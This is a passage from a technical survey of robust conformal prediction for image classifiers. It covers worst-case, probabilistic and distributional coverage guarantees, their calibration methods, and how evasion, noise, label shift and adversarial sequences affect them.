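*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applies the same idea to systems that return one answer. A robustness certificate is a yes-or-no check. If an input passes, the model's answer is the same everywhere in the ball, including at the unknown clean input. Smoothing needs about 2,000 network runs per image to provide such certificates.

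Their substitute is a cheap check that uses one noisy copy, for example whether the model's highest probability exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off comes from conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits the average of a chosen loss. A false approval, in which the check approves an attacked input whose answer differs from the answer at the clean input, counts as a loss of 1. The calibration data need no labels, because the check concerns only whether the answer changed. For every permitted alteration,

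P(the answer has changed and the check approves it) ≤ α

On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14 and α = 0.05, the results were:

| Certificate | Images certified | Network runs for the check |
|---|---|---|
| smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 |
| cheap check alone | 56.1% | 1 |
| cheap check, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 779 on average |

The quick check had a reported error rate of 2.3%, within the 5% allowed. Choosing the answer takes another 50 runs, so the whole prediction takes fewer runs by a factor of about 39, not 1,950. The fallback certifies more images than smoothing alone because the quick check also approves some that smoothing would reject.

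The 5% is a share of all inputs, so the share among approved inputs can be higher. If the check approves 56% of inputs and 5% of all inputs are false approvals, about 9% of approvals are false. Smoothing gives a guarantee for each image, whereas the check could fail mainly on one class or one kind of image, just as marginal coverage can. Zargarbashi and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know the test noise, which the system draws afresh for each query. Since the method certifies an answer and returns no prediction set, it does not show whether the answer was correct on the clean input.

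### Attacks that remain outside the guarantee

All of these results assume that the altered input lies in B(X), and Gendler and colleagues warn that their sets may lose coverage if the stated radius is wrong. The guarantee also doesn't extend to calibration data that an attacker has altered, unless the defender adds a poisoning certificate.

A permitted change may alter the true label, but the guarantee still covers only the original label. If the radius r is too large, the sets therefore grow without being guaranteed to contain the new label. Suppose a photograph of a "3" and one of an "8" lie within 2r of each other, so that some image lies within r of both. If the predictor keeps each photograph's label in the set for every image within r of it, its set for that shared image must contain both labels, however good the model is.

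The guaranteed probability is still an average over clean inputs, so an attacker can search for starting inputs on which the predictor fails.

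## Probabilistic robust coverage under random perturbations

A worst-case guarantee allows for the most harmful permitted change to every input, which makes the prediction sets large. Many changes occur without an attacker. A camera sensor, for example, adds grain to every photograph regardless of how hard the photograph is to classify. A predictor that only has to handle such changes can use a much lower threshold.

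Let V be a random perturbation from a fixed distribution, independent of the new example and of the calibration data. Probabilistic robust coverage, which Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023) defined in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, requires

P(Y ∈ C(X + V)) ≥ 1 − α

where the probability runs over the calibration data, the new example and V.

Worst-case coverage implies probabilistic robust coverage if V is never longer than r, because a set that contains the true label at every point of the ball also contains it at X + V. The converse is false, since in the strip example small random perturbations leave coverage near 90%, while adversarially chosen ones of length up to 0.009 reduce it to zero.

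Noise can also fall outside the ball. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each value of a CIFAR image has a total length of about 0.55, more than four times the radius of 0.125 in the experiments of Gendler and colleagues. A worst-case guarantee for that radius does not cover such noise, even though the noise may do very little harm.

### How far random noise moves a score

Suppose that the true label's score is linear in the input, with gradient w. The most harmful perturbation of length r points along w and raises the score by r‖w‖. A random perturbation of the same length changes it by

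r‖w‖ · u

where u is the component along w of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d components add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so u² averages 1/d. The typical change is therefore r‖w‖/√d. A CIFAR image has d = 3,072, and √3,072 is about 55. Half of the random perturbations also lower the score.

With standard normal clean scores and a threshold of 1.28, the difference in coverage is very large:

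| Rise from the most harmful perturbation | Coverage, chosen perturbation | Coverage, random perturbation of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 61% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 24% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 89.6% |
| 55 | 0% | 82% |

If the worst-case perturbation raises the score by 1, the ordinary threshold is already almost exactly right for random noise of the same length, so the defender doesn't need to raise the threshold.

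*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the √d factor for linear classifiers, but trained networks are not linear. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, is nearly flat. The theorem measures flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, it requires this radius to be at least 15,000 times the distance from the input to the boundary. For an input 0.125 from the boundary, the radius must be more than 1,900, while the whole space of CIFAR images is only 55 across.

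Few networks can meet that condition everywhere, so the better evidence is experimental. Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates closely matched the behaviour of several image networks. They studied changes in the top label, but the idea also applies to prediction sets, because deciding whether a label is in the set is a yes-or-no classification whose boundary is where the score equals the threshold. Where that boundary bends sharply towards the inputs, random noise can do more harm than the linear calculation predicts.

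### One noisy copy per calibration example

Because the noise distribution is fixed, the defender can sample from it. For the road-sign classifier, the defender adds a fresh draw of noise to each of the 999 calibration photographs, computes the scores of the noisy versions, and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. A new photograph arrives already noisy. Each example has its own independent noise, so the scores stay exchangeable, as in the method of Yan and colleagues, and the rank argument is enough to prove probabilistic robust coverage of at least 90%.

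Calibrating against an attack known in advance works the same way, but it fails once the attacker switches attacks, whereas sensor noise does not change in response to the threshold.

The guarantee applies to coverage averaged over both inputs and noise. At a 90% level, it can hold when every input's prediction set misses the true label on 10% of noise draws, or when the sets for 10% of inputs miss it on every draw and the rest never do. Limiting how failures are distributed across inputs takes a second requirement.

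### A quantile within each input and a quantile across inputs

Ghosh and colleagues call their method adaptive probabilistically robust conformal prediction, or aPRCP, and it adds such a requirement. It splits the permitted error between inputs and noise, with a parameter s between 0 and α that the user fixes beforehand. For α = 0.1, s = 0.05 and 999 calibration examples, the steps are:

1. Set the outer level to 1 − α + s = 95% and the inner level to (1 − α)/(1 − α + s) = 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7%.
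2. Draw 128 perturbations of each calibration example and compute the true label's score for each noisy copy.
3. For each example, take the 123rd smallest of its 128 scores. This is the inner quantile, which about 94.7% of the noise stays below.
4. Sort the 999 inner quantiles and take the 950th as the threshold.
5. For a new input, return all labels whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With exact quantiles, at least 95% of inputs have an inner quantile at or below the threshold. For each of them, at least 94.7% of the noise draws leave the true label in the set. Coverage is therefore at least

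0.95 × 0.947 = 0.90

We can multiply the two levels without assuming that an input's difficulty is independent of its sensitivity to noise, because the inner level holds separately for each input counted in the outer one. The user also learns more than the average coverage, since for at least 95% of inputs the set contains the true label under at least 94.7% of the noise.

The proof assumes exact quantiles, which would require unlimited data and noise. With finite samples, the thresholds have an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the 90% coverage holds only approximately. The method with one noisy copy does not have this coverage gap.

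The second requirement also raises the threshold. In the linear example with a worst-case rise of 1, one noisy copy per example gives a threshold of 1.28 and 90% coverage. The two-level method gives 1.67 and 95.3% with s = 0.05, or 1.38 and 91.7% with s = 0.01. The outer level accounts for most of the increase in the threshold, 0.36 of 0.39 with s = 0.05 and 0.06 of 0.10 with s = 0.01.

### A simpler version and the gap in its proof

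Ghosh and colleagues also describe a method that adds a fixed amount to the threshold, which is closer to the method of Gendler and colleagues. Let M be a number such that the noise raises the true label's score by more than M in at most a fraction η of draws. The method calibrates on clean data at the level (1 − α)/(1 − η) and adds M to the threshold. For α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the clean level is again 94.7%, and Ghosh and colleagues multiply 0.95 by 0.947 to reach 90% coverage.

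This time the multiplication needs an assumption that the paper does not state. The proof uses only the draws in which the rise is at most M, and assumes that the clean scores in those draws have the same distribution as all clean scores. This holds if the size of the rise is independent of the clean score, which is not true in general.

Suppose that 5.3% of inputs have a very high clean score, which noise does not change. In a separate 5% of draws, the noise lifts a low score far above the threshold. The prediction set misses the true label in both groups, so coverage is 94.7% − 5% = 89.7%. This is the lowest value possible, since the two kinds of failure can at most add up. When α is 0.1, coverage therefore falls at most about 0.3 percentage points below the 90% target, and calibrating at 1 − α + η, here 95%, removes this shortfall. Finding M is the larger obstacle, and Ghosh and colleagues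 prefer the two-level method because it doesn't require knowing M.

### Results on photographs

They tested the two-level method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with a 90% coverage target, 50 runs, and the same radii as Gendler and colleagues (0.125 for CIFAR and 0.25 for ImageNet). For the noisy test, they applied 128 random perturbations to each image, with lengths varying up to the radius. For the attacked test, they used a gradient attack on each image.

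| Test images | Ordinary predictor | Smoothing method of Gendler and colleagues | Two-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| random noise, ordinary networks | below 90% | well above 90%; with APS, about 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet | close to 90%, with about 20 fewer labels on both |
| gradient attack, networks trained on noisy images | below 80% | above 95% | within 2 points of 90%, with over 10 fewer labels on both |

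On clean CIFAR images, the two-level method also had smaller sets than smoothing and coverage closer to 90%.

The noisy comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because smoothed scores need a network trained on noisy images and these networks had ordinary training. Yan and colleagues ran the smoothing method on suitably trained networks at the same radii. With APS, its sets on attacked images averaged 16.2 labels for CIFAR-100 and 51.7 for ImageNet. Their own repaired method, which certifies worst-case coverage, averaged 12.4 labels for CIFAR-100 and 10.3 for ImageNet with the probability score and 1,024 noisy copies per image. The two-level method may therefore have lost much of its advantage in set size since 2023. It is still faster, because it runs the network once for each new input.

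The experiments also use settings for which the theorem does not guarantee 90% coverage. Its lower bound on coverage is the product of the inner and outer levels. The main runs on noisy images set the inner level to 90%, so a 90% guarantee would need an outer level of 100%, which no finite calibration set can provide. In an appendix, the outer level goes up to 99% with the inner level at 90%, so the bound is at most 89.1%. Measured coverage can still be close to 90%, because it can exceed the bound.

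The ordinary predictor's shortfall under random noise is harder to explain. In the earlier experiment by Gendler and colleagues, an attack of length 0.125 cut coverage on CIFAR-10 to 27%, the drop that a score increase of about 1.9 causes in the normal example. Random noise of that length should then move the score by about 0.035, too little to notice. Either these networks' scores curve sharply near the images, or something else in the experiment lowered coverage.

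The results under attack are encouraging, but no theorem supports them. An attacked image is not an independent random draw, and 128 random draws don't come close to the worst case. For a linear score on CIFAR, the largest increase in the score among 128 random draws is typically about a twentieth of the maximum possible increase. The chance that a single draw achieves even half the maximum is less than 1 in 10¹⁹⁰. Ghosh and colleagues say that setting the inner level to 100% recovers the worst case, which is true of exact quantiles but not of quantiles estimated from any number of samples a computer could draw.

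Three other factors probably account for the coverage under attack. Training on noisy images had already made the networks much more robust, raising accuracy under attack from 27% to 68% on CIFAR-10 and from 12% to 42% on CIFAR-100. The outer level may have been above 90%, as in the appendix. The attacks also differed. The ordinary predictor was tested against plain PGD, and the two-level method against a version designed for smoothed classifiers, although it does not smooth its scores. Calibration noise seems to have mattered little, since the results under attack hardly changed when Ghosh and colleagues varied its radius from 0.125 to 1.0 on CIFAR-100.

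### Noise that differs from the calibration noise

The noise in use may differ from the noise the defender simulated. For this case, Ghosh and colleagues prove a version of their theorem that raises the inner level by d, a bound on the difference between the two noise distributions. They state the bound for the densities at each perturbation, but the argument holds if d instead bounds the difference in the probability of any event. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.05, d cannot exceed 5.3%, because the inner level would then exceed 100%.

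In their tests, calibration noise ranged in length from 0 to 0.125, and test noise from 0 to 1, 2 or 3. Coverage fell as the test radius grew. They report that setting d = 0.1 restored the target coverage, but the theorem cannot be the reason. When test lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 87.5% of test perturbations are longer than any in the calibration data, so the true d is at least 0.875. Setting d = 0.1 pushes the inner level to 100% or more, which amounts to taking the highest score among each example's noisy copies.

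Unlike sensor grain, blur and bad lighting change all the pixels in a coordinated way, so the √d argument gives no protection. On ImageNet-C, with a threshold from clean images, *Predicted Class Correction* measured 50% coverage under moderate defocus blur and 23% under severe blur. The definition can still include such corruptions if V stands for a random choice of corruption and severity. The defender then corrupts each calibration image at random, with corruptions and severities in the same proportions as in deployment, and average coverage returns to 90%.

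Coverage on some images can be far below that average. If a tenth of the photographs are blurred, a predictor with 95% coverage on sharp images and 45% on blurred ones still meets a 90% target. But a camera that slips out of focus blurs every photograph, so its user would get only 45% coverage until somebody repaired it.

The distribution of perturbations is often a guess. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) studies probabilistic robustness, which is how often a model fails under random perturbations, and proposes a conservative risk estimator for cases where the distribution is unknown.

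### Random noise and chosen noise

The case for probabilistic robust coverage depends on the kind of failure the user fears. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) argues that worst-case analysis suits security and malicious settings, while in benign settings it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. Engineers already state the reliability of an emergency shutdown system as a probability of failure per demand, and coverage under realistic noise fits that practice. Ghosh and colleagues compare their work to probabilistically robust learning, a training method from 2022. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents that method as a middle ground between average-case training, which is brittle, and worst-case training, which is overly conservative.

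None of this helps once an opponent picks the perturbation, because the choice depends on the input and V is no longer independent of it. Even an opponent restricted to a random subspace can do harm. Fawzi and colleagues found that the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace needs to be only about √(d/m) times as long as the worst perturbation overall to have the same effect. For an opponent who can search only 31 random directions of a CIFAR image, 1% of the total, that is about 10 times as long, compared with 55 times for a single random direction. For a worst-case rise of 10 in the table above, this opponent could raise the score by about 1, and coverage would be 61% instead of 89.6%.

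The gap between random and adversarially chosen noise also shrinks when inputs have few features. With ten features (d = 10), √d is only about 3. In Li's intrusion data, random changes made without any search cut coverage far below the nominal 95% on two of the three benchmarks.

Later work on conformal prediction has mostly used random noise for a different purpose, as a defence that the system itself adds against chosen perturbations. Two methods by Zargarbashi and colleagues do this with a single noisy copy, one for prediction sets (2025) and one for certificates (2026). The 2026 paper argues, much as Zhao does, that certifying every input separately is wasteful when most inputs are clean, but it still lets the attacker choose the worst perturbation for each input.

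## Distributional robust coverage under shifted populations and arbitrary sequences

Worst-case and probabilistic robust coverage both start from a clean input that an attacker or random noise then alters. A defender can instead limit how far the whole population of test cases may differ from the population behind the calibration data. Write D for the distribution of the calibration examples and D′ for the distribution of the test example, each covering inputs and labels together. Distributional robust coverage requires

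P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α for every D′ with distance(D, D′) ≤ ρ

The attacks that the guarantee covers depend on the choice of distance, because an attack can be close to the clean data under one distance and as far away as possible under another.

### Total variation

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It also equals the smallest share of examples one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. If an attacker replaces 5% of the photographs reaching the road-sign classifier, the distance is at most 0.05.

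Once the calibration set is fixed, coverage is the probability of a single event, that the true label scores at or below the threshold. This probability is lower under D′ than under D by at most the distance between the two distributions. If the distance is 0.05, a predictor with 90% coverage under D has at least 85% under D′.

The theorem of Barber and colleagues is more general because it applies even when every calibration example comes from a different distribution. It compares the data before and after swapping the new example with an old one. For independent data, its bound on the lost coverage is at most twice the average distance between the calibration examples and the new one. If only the test example has shifted, by 0.05, the theorem allows a loss of up to 9.75 percentage points, nearly double what the direct argument allows. Its bound is much better when the calibration data are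 mixed. For example, if the label is a coin flip that lands heads 51% of the time on even days and 49% on odd days, a long enough sequence of labels is almost as far as possible from any exchangeable one, but the bound still limits the loss to 4 percentage points.

Barber and colleagues also give recent calibration examples more weight, which shrinks the bound on the loss of coverage when the data drift. On the Australian electricity data, this raised average coverage over the whole period from 85.2% to 89.0% and widened the intervals by about 7%. After a sudden change, the bound is wᵏ, where each calibration example has w times the weight of the one after it and k is the number of observations since the change. With w = 0.99, the bound is 37 percentage points after 100 observations and 5 points after 300. If an attack begins with the next input, k = 0 and the bound is 100 points. Barber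 and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage for a test point unrelated to the earlier data without further assumptions.

Total variation distance is a poor measure of evasion attacks. If an attacker changes every photograph by an invisible amount, and the altered photographs never occur naturally, the distance between the original and altered distributions is 1, the maximum. The distance between the scores is smaller, and the theorem of Barber and colleagues depends only on that distance. In the example with standard normal scores, raising every true-label score by 0.5 creates a distance of 0.197 and cuts coverage by about 12 points. But a defender who allows for replacing 19.7% of the scores would have to calibrate at 109.7% to guarantee 90% coverage, which is impossible, even though adding 0.5 to the threshold would restore the lost coverage.

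Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, criticise total variation for ignoring where two score distributions differ. Moving 5% of the scores around far below the threshold costs no coverage, while moving them across it costs 5 points, and the distance can be the same. Xu and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance W instead, the average distance that scores have to travel to turn one distribution into the other, and show that

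change in coverage ≤ √(2LW)

where L is the highest density of the clean scores. In the normal example, a rise of 0.5 gives a bound of 63 points, much worse than the 19.7 from total variation. The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far scores move, but it too adds up movements at every score level, including those that never reach the threshold.

Xu and colleagues mainly use the bound as a training penalty for regression models. On six datasets, they reduced the average coverage error to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. They assume that the test data are an unknown mixture of the training sources, but an attacker's data need not fit this assumption.

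### Reweighting the clean population

The f-divergences, another family of distances, compare two distributions through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely an example is under D′ as under D. The divergence is the average of f(ratio) over the clean distribution D, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For the chi-square divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)².

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) constructs prediction sets with almost exactly the right coverage for every test distribution in an f-divergence ball around the clean one. The method needs only exchangeable training data, and it estimates the size of the expected shift so that the user doesn't have to supply it. The experiments include newly collected versions of the CIFAR and ImageNet test sets.

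For the chi-square divergence, a short calculation gives the worst case. Let c be the predictor's coverage on clean data. The most harmful reweighting makes all covered examples less likely by one common factor and all missed examples more likely by another. If coverage falls from c to z, the divergence is (c − z)²/(c(1 − c)). For a ball of radius ρ, therefore,

lowest coverage = c − √(ρ · c(1 − c))

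With ρ = 0.1, 90% coverage can fall to 80.5%. To keep 90% coverage everywhere in the ball, the defender has to calibrate at about 96.1%.

This measure suits an attacker who selects genuine inputs. Submitting only inputs from a group with clean probability p multiplies the likelihood of that group by 1/p, which gives a chi-square divergence of 1/p − 1, or 9 for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Guaranteeing 90% coverage within that radius takes a clean coverage level of about 99.9%, and so more than 900 calibration examples. A clean level of 99% is enough to protect every group of that size. The ball requires a higher level because it also contains reweightings that make missed examples 92 times as likely, while selecting a tenth of the population makes them at most 10 times as likely.

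If an evasion attack produces photographs that never occur naturally, their probability under the clean distribution is zero and the likelihood ratio has no finite value. The chi-square divergence is then infinite, even if the attacker alters one photograph in a million, so no chi-square ball of finite radius contains the attack. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection against f-divergences in general in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*. The objection doesn't apply to total variation, which they also count as an f-divergence, because it never exceeds 1.

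A defender can avoid the problem by measuring the divergence between scores rather than between images, because an attacked image may well have the same score as some clean image. Raising normal scores by 0.5 gives a chi-square divergence of 0.28, and a ball of that radius leads to a threshold of about 2.0, although 1.78 is enough. But to choose this radius, the defender must know how far an attack moves the scores, and could then simply add that amount to the threshold.

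The method of Cauchois and colleagues protects against the worst joint change in inputs and labels. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) instead separates a change in which inputs arrive from a change in how labels depend on them, which can make the prediction sets smaller. An attacker who picks genuine photographs by their appearance changes only which inputs arrive. Altering stop signs until they resemble yield signs also changes how labels depend on inputs, because more of the photographs that look like yield signs then have the label "stop".

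### Small moves for everyone, arbitrary changes for a few

Aolaritei and colleagues use the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. A test distribution lies in the ball with parameters ε and ρ exactly when someone could produce it from clean examples by moving each one by at most ε with probability at least 1 − ρ, and otherwise replacing it with anything. The direction of the move, the decision to replace and the replacement may all depend on the clean example. Setting ε = 0 gives the total variation ball of radius ρ, and setting ρ = 0 lets every example move by up to ε but no further.

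The distance is defined on inputs and labels, but the threshold depends only on scores. If the score changes by at most k per unit of distance, the distribution of shifted scores lies in a Lévy-Prokhorov ball around the distribution of clean scores, with parameters η = kε and ρ.

1. Let t be the value that a share 1 − α + ρ of the clean true-label scores do not exceed.
2. Moving an example by at most ε raises its score by at most η. If the attacker only moved examples, a share 1 − α + ρ would still score at or below t + η.
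3. The attacker also replaces at most a share ρ of the examples. Even if all of these previously scored below t + η, a share 1 − α still does.

The robust threshold is therefore

(clean quantile at level 1 − α + ρ) + η

Aolaritei and colleagues also prove that no smaller threshold works for every distribution of scores in the ball. By the same reasoning, a predictor with threshold q has worst-case coverage F(q − η) − ρ, where F is the distribution function of the clean scores.

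With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the level is 95%. For 999 calibration examples, the defender uses the 950th score instead of the 900th and adds η. The general formula of Aolaritei and colleagues gives the 951st, which is one rank higher than necessary because the 950th already covers 95% of clean examples on average. By the earlier rank rule for poisoned data, the 950th score also protects against 50 false calibration scores.

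With standard normal scores and η = 0.5, the threshold is 1.64 + 0.5 = 2.14, which gives 98.4% coverage on clean data and 90% in the worst case. The ordinary threshold of 1.28 would give 73% in the worst case.

The threshold rises steeply as ρ approaches α. Without the local part (η = 0), the figures for α = 0.1 are:

| Share ρ that may change arbitrarily | Rank among 999 scores | Threshold, normal scores | Worst-case coverage of the ordinary threshold |
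|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1.28 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 920 | 1.41 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 950 | 1.64 | 85% |
| 0.08 | 980 | 2.05 | 82% |
| 0.099 | 999 | 3.09 | 80.1% |
| 0.1 | none | infinite | 80% |

When ρ = α = 0.1, the attacker can give a tenth of the examples scores above any finite threshold. To reach 90% coverage, the predictor must then cover every remaining example, and no finite threshold does that when scores have no upper limit. The score 1 − p(y | x) is at most 1, but a threshold of 1 puts every label in the prediction set.

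The theorem assumes that the test example is independent of the calibration data, but its proof also covers an attacker who chooses a distribution in the ball after seeing the threshold. The proof fixes the calibration set and then bounds coverage for all distributions in the ball simultaneously.

### Where each attack lies

The ε part of the ball corresponds to evasion. An attacker who moves every input by at most r and leaves the labels alone produces a distribution with ε = r and ρ = 0. The defence is the same as for worst-case coverage, which adds a bound on how much the score can rise to the ordinary threshold.

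The ρ part describes an attacker who controls a share of the traffic. Suppose a website receives 1,000 photographs a day, 50 of which come from the attacker, and the threshold is the 950th score. The sets cover about 95% of the 950 honest photographs, so even if the predictor misses all 50 of the attacker's, overall coverage is about 90.25%. The guarantee holds, although coverage on the attacker's photographs is zero. That may be acceptable if the operator cares about overall quality of service, but not if a single forbidden picture getting through would cause the harm.

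An attacker who selects among genuine inputs shifts the distribution much further. Suppose the attacker submits only genuine inputs from a group with clean probability p. The event "the input belongs to the group" has probability 1 under attack and p on clean data, so the total variation distance is at least 1 − p, and here it equals 1 − p. The distance is 0.8 for the night photographs, which make up a fifth of the population, and 0.9 for Hu and Su's attacker, who targets a tenth of the questions. A 90% guarantee has a finite threshold only for ρ below 0.1, so it covers only attackers whose group makes up more than 90% of the population.

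| Attack | Total variation | Chi-square divergence | Lévy-Prokhorov ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| moves every input by at most r, to inputs that never occur naturally | 1 | infinite | ε = r, ρ = 0 |
| replaces a share ρ of the traffic with inputs that never occur naturally | ρ | infinite | ε = 0, share ρ |
| submits only genuine inputs from a group with probability p | 1 − p | 1/p − 1 | share of at most 1 − p |

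Selection and evasion can produce the same distribution. In the strip example, an attacker who submits only genuine inputs from the missed strips uses a tenth of the interval, which gives a total variation distance of 0.9 from the original distribution. Moving every input right by at most 0.009, into the strip of its own cell, produces the same distribution, so a ball with ε = 0.009 and ρ = 0 contains this selection attack. Small changes can't reproduce every selection attack, however. For example, no comparably small change turns a daylight photograph into a night one.

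### Tests on noisy images and wildlife cameras

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the Lévy-Prokhorov threshold at α = 0.1 with the score −log p(y | x) on ImageNet and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They added independent random noise between −u and u, in units of the pixels' standard deviation, to every pixel of the test images, with u set to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They also replaced the labels of a random 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the test images with a neighbouring label. Over 30 random splits, the ordinary predictor lost more coverage as these changes grew, while the Lévy-Prokhorov threshold and a chi-square version of the method of Cauchois and colleagues both kept at least 90% coverage. The two robust methods produced sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the Lévy-Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST.

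They set ρ to the fraction of changed labels, as the theory suggests. For the score shift η, a proven limit that holds everywhere in the input space was too loose, so they instead used η = 2u throughout, after finding that a factor of 2 was enough. With u = 1, this adds 2 to the threshold, which admits labels with probabilities as low as 1/7.4 of the previous cut-off. The chi-square method needed more tuning, with a new radius for each setting.

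The label changes were random, and so was the noise that the factor of 2 reflects. Random noise moves a score much less than an attacker's changes of the same size, so the experiments do not test the guarantee against evasion.

The third test used iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs of animals in 182 classes. Aolaritei and colleagues calibrated on photographs from the camera positions in the training data and tested on photographs from other positions. They tried a grid of values for η and ρ, and the best combinations with 90% coverage gave sets of about 7 labels. They found these combinations by measuring coverage on the shifted data, which a defender cannot do before an attack. They leave automatic estimation of the two parameters to future work.

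### Raising the level or raising the value

Aolaritei and colleagues correct the threshold in two ways, raising the quantile level for ρ and adding an amount for η. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relates the first correction to conformal prediction and the second to distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the decision with the best worst case over a set of distributions, often a Wasserstein ball around the observed data. Applied to calibration scores, distributionally robust optimisation adds a radius to the threshold and leaves the quantile level unchanged.

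Raising the level by a small amount raises the threshold by about that amount divided by the density of the scores at the threshold. In the normal example the density is 0.176, so going from 90% to 92% should raise the threshold by about 0.11, and the exact increase is 0.12. When high scores are rare, a small increase in the level can raise the threshold a lot.

Long and colleagues compare the two corrections for a user who wants the nominal coverage for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, the kind of promise that Vovk studied. Without any shift, the conformal version adds his margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the level. The optimisation version adds

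(1/m) · √(ln(2/δ)/2n)

to the threshold, provided that the scores lie in a bounded interval and their density there is at least m. In the strip example, the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so m = 1. With n = 999, δ = 0.05 and a nominal level of 90%, the conformal threshold is about 0.939 and the other about 0.943. In practice m is usually unknown, so users tune the radius and lose the guarantee. Long and colleagues recommend the conformal correction by default, although the added radius has the advantage of giving a finite threshold for very small calibration sets.

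For shifted test data, they prove that the same kind of promise holds for a threshold at level

1 − α + ρ + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

plus η. With n = 999, δ = 0.05, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, this is the 989th score plus η, compared with the 950th for the average guarantee. The largest share of traffic the attacker may control also drops, from just under 10% to about 6%. The square-root term is generous, and an exact binomial calculation would choose about the 961st score instead.

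They tested these thresholds on ImageNet-C, calibrating a ResNet-152 on 1,000 clean images and testing it on the other 49,000 after adding noise, motion blur or fog. Under Gaussian noise, the ordinary predictor's coverage fell from 87% at the mildest of five severities to 50% at the strongest. With η = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02, the results for the mildest motion blur were:

| Threshold | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage | Median set, of 1,000 labels |
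|---|---|---|
| Aolaritei and colleagues | 74.5% | 2.5 |
| raised level, Long and colleagues | 100% | 6.8 |

The version with an added radius gave a median set of 10.7 labels. In 34% of trials it pushed the threshold above 1, so the set contained all 1,000 labels. This is a risk with the score 1 − p(y | x), since the clean threshold may already be close to 1. Long and colleagues chose η and ρ so that the threshold of Aolaritei and colleagues would reach 90% coverage at the mildest severity. Under stronger corruption, coverage often fell short of 90% even with the raised level. A distributional guarantee doesn't cover shifts outside its ball, and the calibration data can't be used to detect when a shift is outside it.

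### Arbitrary sequences

Online methods do not need a ball of distributions. They make predictions one after another, learn after each whether the set contained the true label, and adjust. As Barber and colleagues describe it, the method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021 lowers the nominal coverage level for the next prediction when recent coverage is above the target and raises it when recent coverage is below.

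Write αₜ for the error rate that the method uses at step t, and let missₜ be 1 if the set at step t omitted the true label and 0 otherwise. After each prediction,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

where γ is a small step size. If αₜ is zero or negative, the set contains every label. If it is 1 or more, the set is empty. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

number of misses = αT + (α₁ − α_T₊₁)/γ

The method cannot miss while αₜ is zero or negative, so αₜ never falls below −γ. The number of misses in T predictions is therefore at most αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ. With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this bound is a tenth of the predictions plus 21, so the miss rate over 10,000 predictions is at most 10.21%.

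This argument doesn't rely on probability, so it holds for any sequence of inputs and labels, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the current αₜ. It therefore covers selection, evasion and replaced traffic. But it only limits the average miss rate over the whole sequence. With these settings, an attacker who can cause a miss whenever the set leaves out a label can cause 23 misses in a row at the start. These make αₜ negative, and the method then returns every label until αₜ recovers. After that, the attacker can cause about one miss for every nine covered predictions, and most of those nine use sets that contain every label.

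The method also needs feedback after each prediction, either the true label or at least whether the set contained it. A shop that forecasts tomorrow's sales will have the true figure a day later, but a car that reads a road sign usually gets no such feedback. An attacker who controls the feedback can report false misses to enlarge the sets, or hide real misses to shrink them. The bound then holds only for the reported labels.

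Even with honest feedback, a long-run miss rate of 10% is a weak guarantee because it is easy to achieve. The useless procedure from earlier, which returns every label nine times out of ten and otherwise none, achieves it against any attacker if it returns the empty set at every tenth prediction. It needs no model or feedback, and its miss rate stays closer to 10% than the method above guarantees.

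Bastani and colleagues, in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022), set a stricter target for sequences that an adversary may choose. Coverage must be close to the nominal level among the predictions made with each threshold, and within each group of inputs on a user-supplied list. Alternating full and empty sets fails this test, because coverage is 100% at the threshold that gives full sets and zero at the one that gives empty sets. The method still needs the true labels. Like any long-run guarantee, it is informative about a threshold or group only after many such predictions, so an attacker can still do harm with a few inputs from a rare group, and the guarantee does not cover groups missing from the list.
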